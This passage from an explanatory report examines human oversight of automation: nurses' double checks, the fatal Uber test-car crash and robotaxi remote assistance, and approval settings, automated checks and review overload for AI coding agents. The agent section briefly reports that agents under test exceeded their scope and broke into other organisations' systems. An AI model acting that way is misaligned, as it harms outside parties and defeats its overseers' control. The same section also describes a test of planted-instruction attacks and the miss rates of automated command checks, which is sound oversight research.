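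| Errors per 100 doses without a complete double check | 71 | 37 |
| Odds of an error with a double check, relative to without | 0.89 (0.65–1.21) | 0.71 (0.54–0.95) |

The error rates are high because the researchers also counted departures from manufacturers' instructions and hospital policy, and one dose could contain several errors. The last row adjusts for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances. A value below 1 means fewer errors, and the range in brackets shows the statistical uncertainty.

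The researchers' conclusion that the required checks, as nurses performed them, made patients no safer is slightly too strong. The range of plausible effects includes no effect, but also a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error. Only 231 doses in this group lacked a complete check, which limits the comparison. The study also could not show whether independent checks work, because it included too few of them.

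Optional checks were more clearly associated with fewer errors. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for one, so they may have asked when they were uncertain and a colleague could help most. But nurses were also more likely to ask when they were not multitasking, so calmer conditions may partly explain the better results.

Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, not counting the time spent looking for her. Across the hospital, this came to about 133 nursing hours a day and A$2.7 million a year.

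### What trials and reviews add

In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019) reviewed 13 studies that measured either the effect of double-checking or how often nurses did it, and rated only three as good. In one of the three, double-checking was associated with fewer errors. Another found no significant association, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the procedure. None of the 13 examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients. The reviewers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that two nurses make fewer errors than one.

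The good-quality study that favoured double-checking came from a Finnish hospital, where observers watched 1,058 medication administrations. The odds of an error were 56% lower when nurses had double-checked. But nurses were not randomly assigned to double-check or not, so the double-checked medicines may have differed from the others in other ways.

Randomised trials should avoid that problem, but each had weaknesses of its own:

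- On three wards for older patients, errors fell from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 doses with double-checking. The researchers relied on charts and voluntary incident reports, which miss many errors. Their rates were more than 200 times lower than those in Sydney, where observers watched the nurses and counted a wider range of errors.
- In a trial of insulin injections, the apparent benefit was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for the fact that each nurse gave many injections. The double-checking nurses had also reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched the records of the other group.
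- In a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, 33% of the pairs told to double-check found a wrong dose, compared with 9% of the others. All the double-checking pairs found a wrong drug, compared with 54%. But one group was handling insulin and the other midazolam, a sedative, and nurses may be more careful with insulin anyway.

The simulation also showed how a second nurse can do harm. Some first nurses noticed something odd, but their partners wrongly reassured them or hurried them along. These nurses might have checked again if they had been working alone.

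The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organisation, answered the review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. ISMP accepted that good studies were scarce but still recommended independent double checks if hospitals used them judiciously. The Sydney researchers replied that the evidence did not justify this confidence. The two sides are partly discussing different practices. ISMP recommends independent checks for selected medicines, while the Sydney results almost entirely concern primed checks for most medicines. Those results are a good reason to doubt a blanket rule, but they do not test ISMP's more selective proposal.

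Selective checking has little direct support so far. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, found that 38% had a second nurse check only the preparation of high-alert drugs, which can do serious harm if someone makes a mistake. Their odds of reporting at least five errors a year were six times those of units that double-checked everything. This is limited evidence for checking every drug, because units with no second check did not differ significantly from those that checked everything, which is hard to explain if the checks themselves made the difference. The units also reported their own errors, so those with the best reporting could appear the least safe.

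### Why nurses check together

On the English children's wards, most medicines officially needed two independent checks. One nurse told Sutherland and colleagues that a nurse would typically hold up the bottle and name the drug and the amount she wanted, and her colleague would say yes or no. This gave the hospital the two signatures it required.

Nurses had practical reasons for doing so. They were short of time and colleagues, and the rooms for preparing medicines were often too small for two people to work properly. They also saw little point in recalculating a familiar dose that had not changed for three shifts. Some rules seemed arbitrary. At one hospital, a child's asthma inhaler needed one nurse, but it needed two if a yellow spacer, a tube that makes the inhaler easier to use, was attached.

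These explanations fit the wider research. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses were less likely to double-check when they were interrupted, had heavy workloads, worked in crowded rooms, had no second nurse available or believed the medicine carried little risk. Most of these are features of the workplace, which another reminder to follow the policy would not change.

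A junior nurse doing a double check may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation of a drug, whereas a sailor on an aircraft carrier has explicit protection for stopping a landing. Each nurse may also take less care because the other is checking, as Sagan predicted for guards.

Lack of time may not be the whole explanation. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff took part in a simulation containing eight deliberate errors and hazards. They completed a median of only one of the seven items in the double check, most commonly checking the dose, which 48% did. They still dealt correctly with a median of six of the errors and hazards, so people can evidently look for errors without following the procedure meant to find them.

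### Making the second check worth having

Zhao and colleagues found that adherence reportedly improved after hospitals combined training with visual reminders, gave nurses regular feedback or used barcodes to audit their checks, but the evaluations were few and inconsistent. Better adherence also may not be a real gain if researchers count a second signature as a check, since the Sydney nurses scored highly by that measure. The reviewers recommend that hospitals define an independent check, require it mainly in riskier situations, and provide the staff and space to do it.

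Another option is to let nurses decide whether to double-check, as a cancer centre in Singapore did after trying and failing to make the checks independent. Staff reported six to eight errors a year before the change and four a year afterwards. These numbers are too small to show that the centre became safer, particularly as they depend on what staff chose to report. However, reported errors did not rise, as they might have if double-checking had been a strong safeguard.

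A scanner could also take over part of the second nurse's job. In *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology to ensure safe medication dispensing*, pharmacists at a children's hospital said that scanning saved time by replacing a colleague's manual check of the medicine. There is a good case for dividing the work this way, because a nurse and a scanner should fail together less often than two nurses talking each other through the same task. Scanning is not affected by deference to a senior nurse or by the assumption that today's dose is the same as yesterday's, and a nurse can read a label that the scanner cannot.

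The advantage disappears if the nurse stops checking because the scanner is there. Koppel and colleagues found that some nurses relied on the scanner's alarms instead of comparing the label with the order, which left one check where the hospital had intended two. A scanner also cannot replace a second person's calculation of how much liquid to draw from a bottle, because the barcode identifies the bottle, not the amount in the syringe.

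## Partly automated cars and robotaxis: people assigned to supervise a machine that drives

A nurse who relies too much on a scanner still has to prepare the medicine and give it to the patient, but the driver of a partly automated car may have nothing to do for long periods except watch for the car's mistakes. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency, but she spent most of the last six seconds before the crash looking down.

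### Who has to watch at each level

SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, which assign duties to the car and the human. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver must watch the road constantly and respond to hazards. At Level 3, the car does all the driving in certain conditions, and the driver must be ready to take over when alerted. A Level 4 car needs no human to take over as long as it stays within set limits, such as a mapped area or good weather. A Level 5 car has no such limits.

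A Level 2 driver is therefore responsible for steering and braking that the car performs. This mismatch creates monitoring work, as in the Schiphol simulations. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) warns that marketing names such as Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, can confuse the public about how much the car does.

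Uber was aiming for Level 4, but because its software was unfinished, the company gave its test operators much the same duty as a Level 2 driver.

### What the operator had to do, and what she did

Uber's procedures required the operator to monitor the road and the software, with her hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake. She had to note unusual events on a tablet and take over to avoid a collision. Uber expected her to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the software misidentified something, so she had to judge how long she could safely wait.

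Vasquez had completed at least three weeks of training and had supervised the car on this route 73 times. Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. On the night of the crash, she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking towards the bottom of the centre console. One look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the car hit Herzberg a lap later. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times.

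Explanations of what she was looking at differ, but in all of them she was not watching the road. Records from a video service show that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its data showed that she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes. According to Newsday (2023), her lawyers later said she was looking at a work messaging app on a company phone on her knee, while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. But she had told the NTSB that the company phone was on the passenger seat and her own was in her purse.

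### What the software detected

The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, changing several times | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
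| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software recognises an emergency but holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alert sounds and the software starts a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Vasquez takes the wheel at 39 mph |

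Each time the classification changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Uber also had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The company knew that they did, because it used motorised dummies to train its operators for such encounters, but it left the operator to handle them.

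Uber had also limited the software's emergency braking because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking, the software took no evasive action for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the software did not alert her that the delay had begun.

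If the danger remained after that second, the software braked hard only when hard braking could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe. The car therefore intervened least in the emergencies that gave its operator the least time to act.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but Uber's modifications switched it off whenever the self-driving software was in control. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in independent track tests, a standard car of the same model also either avoided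 a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

### The safeguards that Uber lacked

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record what the software did. The company then gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars, reasoning that a new tablet had made the recording easier. A second person could have noticed a hazard or reminded the driver to look up. According to Fortune (2019), Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, used two people per car.

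A camera recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, and it retrained nine and dismissed the rest. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. No device warned operators in real time when they looked away.

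Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. Arizona did not fill these gaps, because it required a safety statement only for tests with nobody in the car. In effect, the state treated an operator's presence as enough protection, without asking how the company would keep the operator attentive.

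The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided Herzberg or reduced the impact. It named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against inattention as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs.

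Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Uber's procedures also required her to operate the tablet, which meant looking away from the road.

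### Why watching is hard

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about industrial plants, that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. One of these tasks is monitoring the machine, although Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person can watch effectively for only about half an hour when little happens. Uber allowed its operators to supervise a self-driving car for up to four and a half hours before a compulsory break.

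Automation takes away operators' practice, but they must take over when something has gone wrong and may then need more skill than before. As a machine becomes more reliable, its operator has less reason to expect a failure. The NTSB calls the resulting lapse automation complacency, and cites research in which people were worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom failed.

*Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control* (Merat and Louw, 2020) reports a driving simulator experiment in which the automation failed without warning. Each driver made one trip while reading roadside signs, which kept their attention on the road, and another on which they also did a visual search task on a screen near the gear lever. With the extra task, drivers took longer to regain control and left their lane significantly more often.

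Even with a warning, people vary greatly in how long they take to resume control. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to take over when there was no emergency. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, with a median of 4.6. When they had been reading, they took between about 3 and 29 seconds, with a median of 6.1. These results show that a system designed around the typical driver would leave some people far too little time. They do not predict how quickly people would react to a pedestrian, because people would probably hurry more in an emergency.

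Drivers supervising an automated car can watch the road and still fail to intervene. Trent Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had people supervise a very reliable car on a test track. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag, which the automation did not avoid. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking at it, although the researchers had explained the system's limits or reminded drivers to pay attention. These drivers had apparently expected the car to avoid it.

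These experiments make Uber's allocation of tasks look worse. Merat and Louw reproduce a well-known list from 1951 in which Paul Fitts and colleagues credited machines with responding quickly and people with judgment and improvisation. In Tempe, Uber gave the operator the task that most needed a quick response. Merat and Louw also suggest giving people less authority to take control after the automation has been driving for a long time, but Uber's operator had full emergency duties throughout the trip.

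### What 103 Tesla users said

Experiments last an hour or two, but owners use their cars for years. For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (2023), Sina Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed 103 people who used Tesla's driver-assistance systems. Both systems required the driver to supervise. Standard Autopilot was meant mainly for motorways, while FSD Beta, an unfinished system Tesla was testing with its customers, also worked on city streets.

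Autopilot users described becoming more relaxed over time in how they used their eyes, hands and feet. Some let their minds wander, and there were accounts of people falling asleep. The car checked for a hand on the steering wheel, but some users attached weights to the wheel to pass the check. This resembles the copied wristbands in hospitals, because the car registers a hand on the wheel even though the driver may not be paying attention.

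FSD Beta, by contrast, made mistakes often enough that users felt they had to be ready for one at any moment, which they found stressful and tiring. The less reliable system kept them more alert, as one would expect from Bainbridge's argument, but supervising the car became harder work than driving it.

The interviews show how people changed their habits, but not how common each habit was or how many crashes it caused. Some drivers acted deliberately, for example by hanging a weight on the wheel, so better information about the system's limits may not change what they do.

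### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure over which they had limited control, and this protects the reputation of the technology.

Elish's main examples are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France flight 447. The control room at Three Mile Island had no direct indicator for the level of cooling water in a vital tank, so operators inferred it from another tank and made the wrong decision. News coverage nevertheless emphasised human error. Elish also gives a case in which coverage did not focus on human error. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating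 to its operators that it had delivered none. By the time the public heard of the accidents, investigators had traced them to the manufacturer. She infers that operators are most at risk of unfair blame immediately after a highly publicised accident, when nobody yet knows the causes.

The aftermath in Tempe fits this description. Within days, the police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the operator might face charges. Vasquez was the only person prosecuted. *What's my role?* (2024), which maps the responsibilities behind the crash, suggests one reason. It could represent Uber only as an institution because there was no public information about which individuals had made the relevant decisions, whereas Vasquez had been named and appeared on video.

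Her control over the outcome fits the term less well. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, she had the information she needed. Nothing blocked her view of Herzberg, and she could disengage the software at once by braking or steering. The company had forbidden phones. She had put hers in the console before the drive began, so boredom on that trip cannot be the whole explanation. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the term to the Uber operator whether or not she could have prevented the crash. This makes the term too broad, since it would then cover any operator whose employer had also made mistakes.

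*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) offers the more useful test of whether the role was too demanding or included conflicting tasks. Uber's operator role had both problems. It required hours of continuous attention, and the operator had to watch the road while occasionally using a tablet. But the operator in this crash was not using the tablet when the car hit Herzberg, and she still had many hours of watching ahead. The flaws in the role make it likely that some Uber operator would eventually have missed a hazard, but they do not excuse her for watching a video, if she was watching one.

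*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) accepts that Vasquez may have been legally liable but questions whether Uber had supported her well enough for her to bear the moral responsibility. It argues that Uber, unlike an individual operator, should have known how automation affects attention. This is a persuasive case that Uber bears some responsibility, but Vasquez may still bear some too. The unfairness lies mainly in the criminal case, which examined her conduct but not the company's decisions. The NTSB examined both, but its purpose is to prevent accidents, and the law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages.

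### Remote assistants for robotaxis

A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel cannot rely on a person in the car to prevent a collision. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, employs remote assistants, but their job is to advise the car. In a 2024 description of the service, Waymo said a car may contact an assistant when it meets something unusual, such as a blocked road. The assistant looks at the camera images and answers a question or suggests a path. The car's software remains in control and can reject the suggestion.

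This allocation is nearly the reverse of Uber's. The software handles emergencies, and a person supplies judgment when the car can wait for it. The assistants also do not have to watch uneventful journeys, because the cars contact them when help is needed.

Tesla began more cautiously when it launched a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat to monitor the car. The employee had the same supervisory duty as Vasquez but no steering wheel or pedals at that seat. In January 2026 Tesla began offering some rides without a monitor on board.

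Companies disclose little about how many cars each assistant covers. Senator Edward Markey questioned several companies about their remote staff, and Waymo told him in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars. Cruise had reported one for every 15 to 20 cars in 2023, before it gave up its robotaxi business.

The ratio means little unless we also know how often the cars need help. Cruise said its cars needed assistance 2% to 4% of the time. At that rate, 43 cars on the road would have one or two requests open at any moment, enough to keep a single assistant fully occupied. Waymo's ratio can work only if its cars need less help, or if many of them are parked.

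Averages also don't show what happens when many cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But some cars sent requests for an assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. A surge in these requests delayed the replies, and stationary cars added to the congestion.

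Regulators have mostly asked for information. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards, require a safety assessment from every company testing such cars and check how each would keep its operators attentive. In May 2025, before Tesla's Austin launch, NHTSA wrote to ask the company how it would supervise its robotaxis, among other things. California goes further and requires companies to maintain a communication link between a driverless car and a remote operator.

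### Monitoring, remote help or legal responsibility

Driver monitoring would have addressed what happened in Tempe more directly than any other remedy. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it installed cameras that sounded a chime if the operator looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. It also brought back the second person, kept the Volvo's emergency braking on and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. A chime could have made Vasquez look up in time, but it would not have helped the 21 drivers on the test track who were already looking at the obstacle.

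Remote assistance would have done little to help Herzberg. Uber's software identified the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to study a camera image and reply. Before that, it had repeatedly changed its classification, but this uncertainty did not make it slow down. A remote assistant can help only if the car detects that it needs help and can stop safely while it waits. The assistant may also become the next person blamed. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* mentions offshore remote operators alongside safety drivers, and in February 2026 a Waymo executive told a Senate committee that some of the company's assistants worked in the Philippines.

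Making the company legally responsible gives the party that designs the car and sets the staffing a stronger reason to pay for safeguards, though it does not help anyone see a pedestrian. American traffic law was not written to hold companies responsible for how a car drives. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because there was no driver. Since July 2026, California law has let police issue a notice of noncompliance to the company instead.

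Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 transfers legal responsibility more completely. Once the government has authorised a car as self-driving, the company behind it is responsible for how the car drives itself, and the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for its driving. The government plans to bring the full system into force in 2027. Drivers would then no longer be liable for what the car does when driving itself, which would remove the mismatch between control and liability, provided that authorised cars really do not need supervision.

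But if the car asks the person to take over, they become responsible again once a set transition period ends. The length of that period will matter a great deal, since some of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers needed more than 20 seconds to take control.

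## AI agents: permission settings and what users do with them

A person using an AI agent can receive a request for approval before each action, and can usually choose which requests to see, whereas someone supervising a partly automated car has to watch the road for the whole journey. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the American AI company Anthropic, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. Anthropic has published detailed figures on how people supervise Claude Code, its agent for writing and changing software, but the company has a commercial interest in showing that users can safely give the agent more freedom.

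### How people assign authority to an agent

Access rights determine what an agent can reach. If a developer gives it a folder of code and a test database but no password for the live database, it cannot change the live data, regardless of its instructions. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a database incident in which the agent could reach both the main data and the recovery data. A warning in the agent's instructions would not have removed that access.

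Approval settings determine which of an agent's actions need someone's consent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the agent asked by default before every file change and command. Users can now choose among several settings.

| Setting | What happens before the agent acts |
|---|---|
| Manual approval | The user approves or refuses the action |
| Allow rule | Commands that match a rule the user has written go ahead without a request |
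| Auto mode | An automated check allows the action or blocks it |
| Bypass mode | The action goes ahead without a request or an automated check |

An organisation's administrators can overrule some of these choices, for instance by switching auto mode off for everyone.

A named person is then responsible for the result. Software teams usually arrange this through a pull request, a proposed set of changes that a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the shared code, and the system records who approved it. Jarmak recommends holding people responsible only for what they can control. Jarmak also recommends testing whether a refusal stops the action, because some review systems record a rejection and still let the change through. Jarmak would extend an agent's authority one type of action at a time, since a good record of editing code, for example, is not evidence that an agent should be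 allowed to delete files.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions individually. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

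Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Newcomers approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, users can oversee an agent effectively without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters.

The two trends fit that interpretation, but not every interruption is a correction. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often supplied missing information or corrected the agent (32%). In another 17% of cases the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. The data also covered only people who had signed up in the previous five months. Anyone with 750 sessions was therefore an unusually heavy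 user who may have worked differently from the start, so the curves do not prove that individuals changed their habits.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a user could often wait and inspect the result. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

Anthropic also examined agents that other companies had built on its models. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, such as searching for unknown security flaws. Both figures are probably too high, because Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions and it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, though a single one could do serious damage.

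The agent makes up for some of the missing supervision by asking questions. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. This helps only when the software detects that it needs help, as with a robotaxi that contacts a remote assistant.

The usage data support the idea that some experienced users supervise differently rather than less. They do not show that these users catch as many mistakes as they would by approving each action. Whether they do depends partly on how well people check the requests they do see.

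### Do people notice a dangerous request?

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. But they reject 39% of the agent's plans for tasks. They evidently do examine some of what they are asked to approve, and a plan gives them more to judge than a single command does.

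Many users had also stopped most of the requests from appearing. By June 2026, about half of command-line users had written their own allow rules. A common type of rule covered a whole programming language, which in practice let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode.

To test how well people check permission requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, recruited through a research company, for a coding study. At one point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission request. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's check blocked 89% of the same commands.

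| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

Combining the testers' decisions with the check would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to just 89.6%, because the testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the check allowed. The two were not fully independent, since the testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed.

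The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and risked nothing of their own, so working developers might refuse more often. But the fall in refusals during long sessions is what one would expect from people supervising a machine that rarely does anything wrong.

Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and Team plans in August 2026. It also cited real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users had chosen their own settings and may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

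Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, agrees that constant permission requests do not make people behave safely. But he points out that the automated check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent evidence. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, an outside company tried 720 times to manipulate the agent in auto mode by planting malicious instructions in material it read, and no attempt succeeded. Willison doubts that any automated check could stop a harmful software package presented as a routine step in running tests. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools they could use to do harm.

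Events in 2026 support his emphasis on access. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents they were testing had exceeded their assigned scope and broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies paused some of their training or testing while they strengthened safeguards.

### Six hours for 200 changes

Even a careful reviewer can run out of time. Suppose a developer has six hours a day for review and a group of agents produces 200 changes. That leaves 1.8 minutes for each change. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, the developer can review only 24 changes that day. The other 176 must wait or go through without a proper review.

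He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The average reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and the typical pull request was nearly twice as long.

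| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of pull requests had tripled, so the percentages do not necessarily show that people had become less diligent. The number that received a human comment rose about 1.7-fold, slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout. Commenting per person therefore stayed roughly constant, and the extra work went mostly into approvals without comment. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

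A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may still have read it carefully and found nothing wrong. AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to go from the first human review to completion, after adjusting for size, author and month, so human reviewers did not simply rush them through.

Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes as AI use grew, and they did not make unusually many bug fixes after AI-written changes. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But these measures could miss security flaws, or code that becomes expensive to maintain years later. The company was also a favourable case because it had unlimited access to AI tools and many new projects.

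Other developers are also using AI to cope with the volume. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. This adds some work, since 89% checked whether an AI reviewer's comments were valid. Only 13% used AI to decide which pull requests to focus on, although in the example of 200 changes, choosing the right 24 to examine could matter more than reading each one slightly faster.

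### The responsibility vacuum

The person who approves the other 176 changes is still formally responsible for them. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that nobody can meaningfully be responsible here. They use "authority" for the formal right to make a decision and "capacity" for the ability to understand it well enough in the time available. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision takes effect and nobody had both the authority and the capacity for it.

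The argument compares two rates. G is the number of decisions that need approval in a given time, and H is the number a person can properly verify. In the example, G is 200 a day and H is 24. While G is no greater than H, the reviewer can understand every decision. As G rises above H, the reviewer has less time for each, and beyond some threshold can no longer work out what a change does or how it might fail. The reviewer still approves changes, but as a ritual, based on signs such as a list of passed tests. This is a double bind, and it can arise even when everybody follows the procedure and all the software works as designed.

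Companies often respond by adding automated tests. Romanchuk and Bondar think this makes matters worse, because a reviewer under pressure will look at the test results instead of the code. A change can pass the tests and still fail in a way they don't cover. The approval record doesn't show whether the reviewer read the code.

The argument is convincing about time, since no amount of training would fit 200 fifteen-minute reviews into six hours. It is weaker on what automated checks do. Romanchuk and Bondar offer no measurements, and at the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers commented on about as many pull requests as before while AI reviews spread to most of them. The automated reviews do not seem to have replaced human comments, though comments are a rough measure of attention. Romanchuk and Bondar limit their claim to decisions that are irreversible or have serious consequences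 if wrong, but they include adding code to the shared version, which developers can sometimes undo quite easily.

They see three options, each with a drawback. A company can limit its agents to work that people can verify, and lose much of the speed it wanted. It can make someone responsible for a whole batch of changes or a whole system instead of each decision. Or it can let the software decide and accept liability as an organisation. Responsibility for a batch seems the most practical when agents produce many similar, low-risk changes, provided that the person in charge can set the tests, inspect a sample and stop a release. Without those powers, that person would face the same double bind.

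### Research that a model "leads"

The same problem affects companies that use AI to develop AI. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had "led" 26% of its research and development work in August. Claude leads when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote this definition in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* and point out that a person could supervise, correct and approve the outputs without understanding them.

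Anthropic produced these figures about its own work. They measure how much the model does and give little indication of how well people supervise it. The definition could fit a researcher who examines 24 results in depth or one who spends 1.8 minutes on each of 200.

Bodkin and colleagues propose that an independent auditor select an important experiment or modification and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI, as a student defends a thesis. At least one of them would have to understand each important aspect, such as the design and how the code behaves. They would not have to explain a model's inner workings better than anyone else in the industry can. If they failed, work on that part and any release that depended on it would stop until they had corrected the problem.

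Such an audit could distinguish two reviewers whose approval records look identical. It would take less time than reviewing everything, because the auditor only samples the work, and reviewers might look more closely if they knew they could be audited. But a reviewer can explain a design correctly and still miss an error in it, so the audits would add to technical checks rather than replace them.

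### Measuring what a person contributes

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, developed a formula for how much a person affects what a system does. They call this causal responsibility, by which they mean actual influence on the outcome rather than a duty or accountability. For a system that recommends an action to a person, the formula is:

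Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the action finally taken, and Y is the automation's recommendation. H here stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is unrelated to the verification rate in the previous argument:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

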